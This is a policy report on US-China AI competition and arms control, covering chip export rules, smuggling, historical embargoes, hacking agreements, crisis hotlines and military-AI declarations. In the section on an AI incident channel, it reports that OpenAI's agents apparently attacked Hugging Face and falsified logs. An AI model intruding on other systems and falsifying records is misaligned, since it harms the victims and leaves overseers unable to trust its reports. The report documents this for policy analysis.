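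Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the bureau attached to the shipments in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. A third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country. Buyers had to screen their own customers. None of the conditions required China to limit its AI development or disclose anything about it.

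The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

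The reported number of chips in Hong Kong may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. At roughly $25,000 a chip, that would pay for about 96,000 chips. Either the rest came from earlier quarters or the unnamed sources overestimated. Even a third of the reported stock would exceed the usual estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. Beijing's own import policy may therefore have kept out more chips in 2026 than smugglers brought in.

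### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent them abroad. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department now says the 2023 rule always covered renting, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable.

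The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its main provisions are these:

- **Renting abroad.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
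- **Five named countries.** Exporters also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The exemption for American companies applies only if the bureau receives reports of the transactions.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- **Shopping and social media.** Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social networks, are exempt from the rental restriction.

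The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take 750 chips about five months. A Chinese company could still train a model like V3 below the limit, but V3 dates from 2024 and frontier models now take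 far more compute.

The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so Chinese companies might rent several small, unconnected clusters. These would be useless for one very large training run but would work quite well for answering customers' questions. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them aren't exported.

The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves. It also depends on whether data centres know their customers. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That helps against careless suppliers, but a front company in Singapore with convincing paperwork could still deceive an honest one.

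### How much gets through

Every estimate of chip smuggling is indirect, because smugglers do not report their sales. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and the often-cited figure of 140,000 is the middle of that range. The Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or about 130,000 a year. The match with the 2024 estimate may be a coincidence, because the newspaper's figure is a minimum and covers a period when buyers had unusually good reason to smuggle.

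Individual cases prove that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

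Renting was probably a larger gap. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times Nvidia's recent rate of licensed sales to China. But the forecast is a rough guide to Chinese use, because it also depends on how many licences the bureau grants and how many other customers the paperwork deters. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

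Chip controls don't stop distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs and requires only an account with an American company. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Those figures don't measure how much the developers' models improved, and they come from a competitor. American companies can check customers' identities or keep their best models private, though both cost them business. Distillation can help China follow closely, but American models would offer little to copy if China drew level.

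### What China can make for itself

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The figure is now old, and it came from a department with an interest in showing that its controls worked. We also can't tell from it how many chips Chinese factories could make on their own, because Huawei had processor dies made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies before anyone noticed. Huawei's main AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, used two dies, so they could have supplied up to a million chips.

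Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths the rated computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022. Huawei compensates by using more chips. In 2025 it sold a 384-chip system that outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip system in total computing speed. Huawei's system used about four times as much electricity, which China can spare more easily than the extra chips.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the controls will have delayed Chinese production of the most advanced chips by many years but not prevented it.

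Small changes in growth greatly change the length of the delay. Suppose American production of AI computing power is 50 times China's, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and doubles every year. If Chinese production triples every year, China catches up in a little under ten years, and if it quadruples, in less than six. If it only doubles, the ratio never changes. Nobody has good enough evidence to say which case is right. China could also undermine the controls well before it catches up, since a fiftieth of a rapidly growing American total may soon be enough to train a model as capable as today's best.

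### What happened to older embargoes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, managed the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. It had no treaty. Its members, eventually 17, met in Paris, agreed by consensus on lists of what not to sell, and enforced them under their own laws.

By the 1980s, Soviet computers were many years behind Western ones. CoCom's export controls probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because the Soviet Union's own policies also held it back. Central planning gave factories little reason to innovate, and in the late 1960s the government chose to copy an IBM computer that was already on the market instead of developing its own designs. China has competing technology companies and sells electronics to the whole world, so an embargo would probably set it back less than the Soviet lag suggests.

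Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Allies also disagreed openly about what to restrict. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave up within months. The November 2026 rule likewise applies to foreign companies that use American technology, and allies again have money at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue.

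The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted rival suppliers instead of working around them. China joined in 2004 with a poor record on non-proliferation. In the early 1980s it had reportedly given Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. It later sold Pakistan centrifuge magnets, and that sale led to China's 1996 promise.

After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, although the group's rules forbid such sales to countries that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Beijing claimed that an agreement made before it joined covered the reactors. The United States had already weakened the same rule to help a partner, persuading the group to exempt India in 2008. Still, supplying reactors under IAEA inspection is far less dangerous than supplying bomb designs. China's conduct had begun to improve before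 it joined, so membership may have been more a sign of the change than its cause.

Neither regime completely cut off its target's supplies. Pakistan bought much of its enrichment equipment from European companies, and the engineer A. Q. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Supply controls helped by making the bomb slower and more expensive to build, which gave diplomats time to persuade some governments to stop. The NPT and American security guarantees gave those governments reasons to agree.

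### A target with controls of its own

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in car motors and weapons. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, car makers in several countries stopped some production because they could not get magnets.

That September the American bureau extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Beijing responded in October with rules that would have covered even foreign goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. When Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, the two governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the American suspension until 10 January 2027. Ng (2026), in *Trump,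 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the trade truce expires the same day.

This episode is the best evidence that China's rise weakens supply control, because China used its own export controls to get an American one suspended. The Soviet Union tried something similar around 1949, when it cut its sales of manganese, which steelmakers need, but American buyers found other sources. Chinese rare earths would be much harder to replace quickly, because refineries take years to build. But China's hold could also weaken, since its restrictions give other countries the same reason to become self-sufficient that chip controls give China.

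Rare earths have not given Beijing a veto either. Washington issued the November 2026 rule while the truce was still in force. Beijing threatened only unspecified countermeasures in response, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

China has few AI chips to spare for other countries, despite Huawei's bid in Egypt. Kessler expected Huawei to sell nearly all its 2025 output at home. If Chinese production grows, Washington will find it harder to pressure countries like Malaysia with threats of tighter licensing. For now, the pressure seems to help. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

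### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters argue that the controls give Washington time and something to bargain with. Critics, including Huang, say that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow and improve its chips until it no longer needs foreign ones.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens Huang's argument. Washington offered the chips and Beijing kept most of them out, so Huawei had a protected market anyway. Beijing had also been spending heavily on its chip industry since at least 2014, before the main controls. But the controls may have hardened Beijing's commitment to making its own chips, and if so, Washington cannot easily reverse that by approving sales later.

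The argument about self-sufficiency applies much less to chipmaking machines. Selling China finished chips takes customers away from Huawei, while selling it machines helps Huawei's suppliers expand. A government worried mainly about the long run could therefore sell fairly good chips and hold back the machines. A government that expects AI to transform the balance of power within two or three years would withhold both, since Chinese factories could not replace the missing chips in time. Much of the disagreement over selling the H200 is about how soon advanced AI will matter.

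The claim about bargaining power is less convincing, because Washington has never offered to relax chip controls in return for limits on AI. It has relaxed them for revenue and better relations, and suspended one for a truce over rare earths. Congress may soon make such a trade harder. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence legislation, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. One would let Congress block chip sales to countries such as China, another would require location tracking, and the third would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best chips are "simply not for sale to our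 foremost enemy". If the bills became law, a president would have less freedom to approve sales, and so would be harder for Beijing to pressure but would also have less to offer in a negotiation.

The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, since Xi raised AI safety with Trump three days after the November rule came out. The Straits Times report suggests that the dispute may still affect their first official dialogue on the subject. A Chinese delegate could fairly ask whether Washington would relax the controls in exchange for any promise about AI. If Washington is ever willing to do so, it will get more in return while China still needs the chips.

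## Whether norms and channels agreed with China hold

Washington and Beijing have made each other modest promises about hacking, military AI and accidents, but Washington has not offered relief from chip controls in return for limits on AI. None of these promises provides for inspections. Such a promise can still be useful if it makes clear what each government must not do, if the other government could notice a breach, and if it changes somebody's behavior.

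### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi made the most measurable of these promises in September 2015. Chinese hackers had been stealing trade secrets from American companies for years, and earlier that month Obama had called this "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. Each government would also respond to the other's requests for help with investigations, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). Ministers would meet twice a year to review the responses, and officials could use a hotline to raise problems with a request. The agreement was not a treaty and set no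 penalties.

The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. That summer Washington had discovered that hackers, probably working for China, had copied the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. The agreement would have allowed this, because the aim was not to help a company. In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai point out that the wording might not protect defence contractors or makers of dual-use technology either, since a government could say it had stolen from them for national security. A government that stole an AI model could make the same claim.

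Security companies could check compliance without Beijing's permission, because they investigate break-ins on their customers' networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 hacking groups it suspected of working from China or for its government. FireEye's count of successful attacks fell from over 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and below five by May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Nearly half of the fall came before the agreement. Hacking also continued afterwards, with 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

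Some Obama officials credited American pressure for the decline, according to MIT Technology Review. In May 2014, shortly before the decline began, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. In the summer of 2015, news reports said the administration was ready to impose sanctions, and Beijing sent one of the Party's most senior officials to negotiate before Xi's visit.

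FireEye also points to changes inside China, where Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of the attacks that stopped may therefore have been ones that Beijing never ordered. The hackers may also have become harder to detect, in which case the real decline was smaller than the measured one.

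The timing gives some support to the view that American pressure caused the drop. Lawfare reports that FireEye's chart shows fewer than ten compromises a month from the autumn of 2015. The count had therefore fallen from 40 within a few months, while Washington was threatening sanctions and Beijing was negotiating. Xi's main reorganisation of the military's cyber forces came only at the end of December. But his anti-corruption campaign had started much earlier, and the military may have changed its habits before the reorganisation.

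The improvement lasted about two years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although attacks had fallen "dramatically" since it was made, according to the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg reports that he had seen China's behaviour worsen over the previous year.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of Chinese hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have just moved the work from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have meant to comply while relations were good, and lost interest when Washington began restricting Chinese investment and imposing tariffs.

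There is evidence for both. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers who they said had worked with the ministry's bureau in Tianjin. The prosecutors dated one of the group's largest campaigns of corporate theft to 2014, which suggests that some state hacking continued throughout the agreement. The resurgence that Joyce described also began before the large tariffs of mid-2018, so the trade war cannot fully explain it. On the other hand, Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks in Southeast Asia increased while those on the United States were falling. That looks like a favour to Washington that Beijing could withdraw, rather than a general change in its attitude to hacking.

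The agreement did reasonably well for a promise with no enforcement. It described the forbidden conduct fairly clearly, outsiders could see many of the breaches, and American companies probably suffered fewer thefts for a while. China later made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada.

The agreement on hacking also depended on the threat of sanctions, which only works while the other side can still avoid them. Once Washington had imposed tariffs for other reasons, Beijing had less to lose by hacking. China's rise has made this kind of pressure harder to apply, because Beijing can now answer American penalties by withholding rare earths.

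In 2015 the two presidents also welcomed a set of voluntary UN norms, including one against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. In February 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, China may not have broken the norm, because the hackers had not yet done any damage.

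### Hotlines that nobody answers

A channel requires less of a government than a norm does, because the government only has to talk. The leaders of China and the United States have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. But in several crises, China would not use the available channels.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and senior Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for many hours. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked the same day to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused.

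Beijing also suspends talks in protest, as it did with arms control talks in 2024. It left a working group on hacking after the United States brought charges in May 2014, and it cancelled several military exchanges after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in August 2022. Most of those exchanges resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

The best evidence that the channels hold comes from October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and he called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. His counterpart took both calls. Relations were bad at the time, but neither call followed a public clash between the two armed forces, so answering probably carried little political risk for Beijing.

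Chinese officers usually cannot say much until the Party leadership has settled its position, which may take days. Beijing also suspects that better crisis communication would make Washington more willing to send ships and aircraft close to China's coast.

A channel with China could still work, but this evidence suggests that a telephone between senior leaders is the wrong design. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened centres where duty officers exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches, without waiting for a political decision. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notices that the treaty required but said it would continue to announce its long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

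The United States wanted something similar with China. In 2015 the White House reported that the two militaries had completed new rules on crisis communications, and that its next priority was a system for announcing missile launches. By September 2024 the two countries still had no standing agreement on launches, though China warned Washington that month before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. In September 2026 the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

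### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs.

China surprised many delegates in April 2018 by supporting a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not support a ban on developing them. Its definition was also very narrow. In papers for the talks in 2018 and 2022, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

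- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the circumstances or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings in ways that go beyond human expectations.

China's 2022 paper calls such weapons "unacceptable" and says that states may use other autonomous weapons if these stay under human control and obey the laws of war. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, which is how most readers understand the list, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want, because commanders already have good reasons to avoid a weapon that they cannot switch off and that attacks anybody. Under that reading, a drone that hunted soldiers by itself for an hour but obeyed an order to return would be acceptable.

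Other governments would also struggle to detect a breach, since most of the five features depend on software. American policy is hardly stricter, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

The convention's ban on blinding lasers shows that a clearer rule can affect China. In 1995 a Chinese state company was marketing a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could damage soldiers' eyes from two or three kilometres away. Governments agreed on the ban later that year, China joined it in 1998, and the company reportedly ended production in 2000. The rule covered a particular kind of weapon, which anybody could see on sale at an arms fair. Blinding lasers also had limited military value, much less than autonomous drones have.

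The convention's parties held their latest review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that an expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Instead, the conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

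The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but several military powers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Their opposition meant that China did not have to say how much it would give up. China could more easily accept a treaty built on its own definition, but that treaty would do little.

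### Who signed the military AI declarations

Groups of governments have also written declarations on military AI outside the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and the United States launched a Political Declaration that year. None of the documents is legally binding.

| Document | United States | China | Countries that endorsed it |
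|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | About 60 |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | 55 by April 2025 |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | About 60 |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | 35 |

The count for the US declaration comes from Camp and Bachman (2025), *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The declaration calls on governments to review the legality of AI weapons, test them, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, and ensure that humans can switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. These are sensible instructions for a defence ministry, but other countries could rarely tell whether the ministry had followed them.

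China endorsed only the Hague document, the most general of the four. The summit documents then became more specific, and China stopped endorsing them before the United States did. The United States declined to sign in 2026, by which time the Trump administration had rejected global rules for AI more broadly. American support for a norm may therefore last only as long as one presidency.

The Seoul document stressed the importance of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Beijing refused to endorse it. Two months later Xi agreed to much the same principle with Biden. China may have objected to some other part of the Seoul text, but its behaviour fits Kühn and Williams's view that Beijing cares a lot about format and status. A joint statement by two presidents puts China on an equal footing with the United States, whereas signing the Seoul document would have made it one of about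 60 countries endorsing somebody else's draft.

### The nuclear promise of November 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words, so each at least acknowledges making the promise.

The promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons covers very little of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes that decision from the larger system of nuclear command, control and communications, which both countries have been exploring how to improve with AI. Suppose an AI system wrongly identifies a routine rocket launch as an attack, with missiles due to land in ten minutes. If a president believes the warning and orders retaliation, a human has made the decision and the government has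 kept its promise. RSIS warns that people under such pressure tend to defer to machines that seem precise and neutral.

American policy was already stricter than this. Since 2022 Washington had said that it would keep a human involved in the president's decision and in every action critical to informing it. The joint statement therefore required nothing new of the United States. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it required anything new of China. RSIS notes that AI plans the two governments published in 2025 did not mention the subject.

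A breach of the promise would be nearly impossible to detect before it was too late, though neither government has much reason to break it. The promise may still make later agreements easier. In October 2025, RSIS considered further steps unlikely in the short term, but within a year the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI.

### A channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and create a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two sides were to meet by November, but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with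 US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

The United States and China had tried official talks on AI before. They agreed to hold them in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later, where the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to complain about American technology restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office. Camp and Bachman describe the results as modest, apart from the nuclear promise.

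Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before both governments could use an incident channel, they would have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country.

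The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how important the first of these steps is. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If they had attacked a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing for about a week, however good the hotline was.

A warning also has to be believable. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would want to call it an accident. To prove that an incident was an accident, an American company might have to show Chinese officials its records of what the agents did, and those records could reveal how its models work. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents falsified some of the logs, so even records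 the company shared in good faith might not be enough proof.

Despite these problems, compliance with the channel is easier to check than compliance with most promises about military AI, because the victim of an AI intrusion will often discover it. If Chinese engineers found American AI agents inside a power company's network and Washington had said nothing, Beijing would know that the channel had failed. The two governments could also make the duty to notify precise, for example by promising notice within 24 hours of learning that an AI system had entered a foreign network without permission. They have not announced any such rule.

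In remarks reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Experts told VOA that the next round would probably take place around the Shenzhen summit later that month. It is not clear whether it did, and by early December neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the dialogue or said the channel was working.

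### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the conversation differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, which Global Times (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention military decisions.

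Bessent's description of the agreement fits several rules. Suppose a Chinese commander orders 500 drones to attack an island, and the drones choose their own targets when they arrive. A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would forbid this, because nobody approved the individual strikes. But Bessent also said the agreement meant that neither side would launch a major operation without human involvement. The commander's order would satisfy that rule, as would nearly all past military operations.

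The Chinese version is vaguer still and may concern a different danger. Keeping AI under human control could mean preventing a civilian system from escaping its developers, the risk Xi had raised in the summer. Bessent's account may still be right, since China's 2025 white paper also says that humans must control weapons. But China has never publicly confirmed the promise he describes, which will make it easier for China to deny having made it.

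Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd adds that the Pentagon had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand its use of AI and drones. The plans are consistent with Bessent's weakest version of the rule but would be hard to reconcile with the strongest one.

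The Geneva conference ended less than two days after the Shenzhen meeting. American diplomats could have proposed in Geneva that humans take part in every military decision made by AI, and asked China to support the idea in public. Instead, the United States opposed the plan for binding rules. It may prefer a private understanding with China to a treaty with 128 parties, but it passed up a good opportunity to find out what China thought it had agreed to.

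Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could publish a one-sentence joint statement on military AI, as Biden and Xi in effect did on nuclear weapons, and say which decisions it covers. If they cannot agree on that sentence, the two governments probably never really shared the understanding that Bessent described.

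## How much of the difficulty comes from China

Arms control for AI would still be hard if China were not rising, because most of the obstacles come from the technology or from the United States. The table compares the present with an imaginary world in which Chinese AI companies are many years behind and not catching up, but everything else is the same.

| Obstacle | Would it remain? | What China's rise adds |
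|---|---|---|
| Inspectors cannot count software | Yes | Little, since a stagnant China could be just as secretive |
| AI has great civilian value | Yes | A second large economy that would lose from a limit |
| Private companies develop AI | Yes | Little, since Beijing has a tighter hold on its companies than Washington has |
| AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate | Yes | Some extra speed from the race |
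| More states become capable over time | Yes, but later | Open-weight models, and perhaps chips, that spread the ability sooner |
| A capable rival has conflicting aims | Mostly no | Nearly all of it |
| The United States is reluctant to accept limits | Partly | A powerful argument against limits |

### What comes with the technology

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports that critics of the comparison point to features of AI, such as its many civilian uses and private developers, and to disagreement among experts about how dangerous it is. These problems don't depend on China's rise and would complicate an agreement even between allies such as the United States and Japan.

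The speed of change alone could make a slow negotiation fail. The SALT talks took two and a half years to produce an agreement. If the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty assumes, it falls about sixteenfold in that time. A compute limit that looked strict when talks opened might be very loose by the time it was signed.

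A different problem is that private companies develop AI. A president could order the armed forces to obey a missile treaty, but would have to make companies obey an AI treaty. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments have plenty of power over these companies but may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. Chesterman adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

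Chesterman also argues that governments rarely build major international institutions without a crisis. The United Nations followed the Second World War, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War. Governments struggle to act together even on climate change, which is slow and on which scientists largely agree. Because AI moves fast and experts do not agree about it, there would be little reason to expect quick action even if every government were friendly.

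### Norms, experts and accidents

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas draws three lessons from nuclear history that apply whoever the rival is. He argues in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, that organised groups of experts can bring about arms control, and that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents.

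The nuclear record gives some support to the argument about norms. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer have them even now, although norms are not the only reason.

Maas calls the expert groups "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem. In the 1960s, American scientists told Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument in 1967, but his government signed a treaty restricting missile defences five years later. The scientists' contribution is hard to determine, because Soviet leaders also feared the cost of a race.

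AI experts may have more trouble playing this role. McNamara observes that they are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. An American researcher who supports or opposes a limit may own shares in a company that the limit would hurt. Chinese experts have less freedom than American ones to contradict their government, but the same was true of Soviet experts.

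The argument about accidents relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", which happens when parts of a complicated, fast-moving system interact in ways nobody foresaw. In November 1979, for example, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI are largely inadequate, since a person can be formally in charge and still not understand what is going wrong.

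In a more recent case, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause was the Pentagon's AI-driven Maven system, which had used old data that still classified the school as a military site. Old data can mislead human planners too, so the error may not be entirely due to AI. But China was not involved, and a promise to keep humans in control would not have prevented the strike.

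A rising rival can make accidents more likely by pushing armed forces to use AI systems too early. It can also make accidents more dangerous if one side mistakes an accident for an attack. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, so conflicting aims are less of an obstacle to rules about accidents than to limits on power. Maas wrote about military AI before today's general-purpose models existed, so his lessons support rules for weapons better than they support a cap on training.

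### What the Soviet Union kept and what it broke

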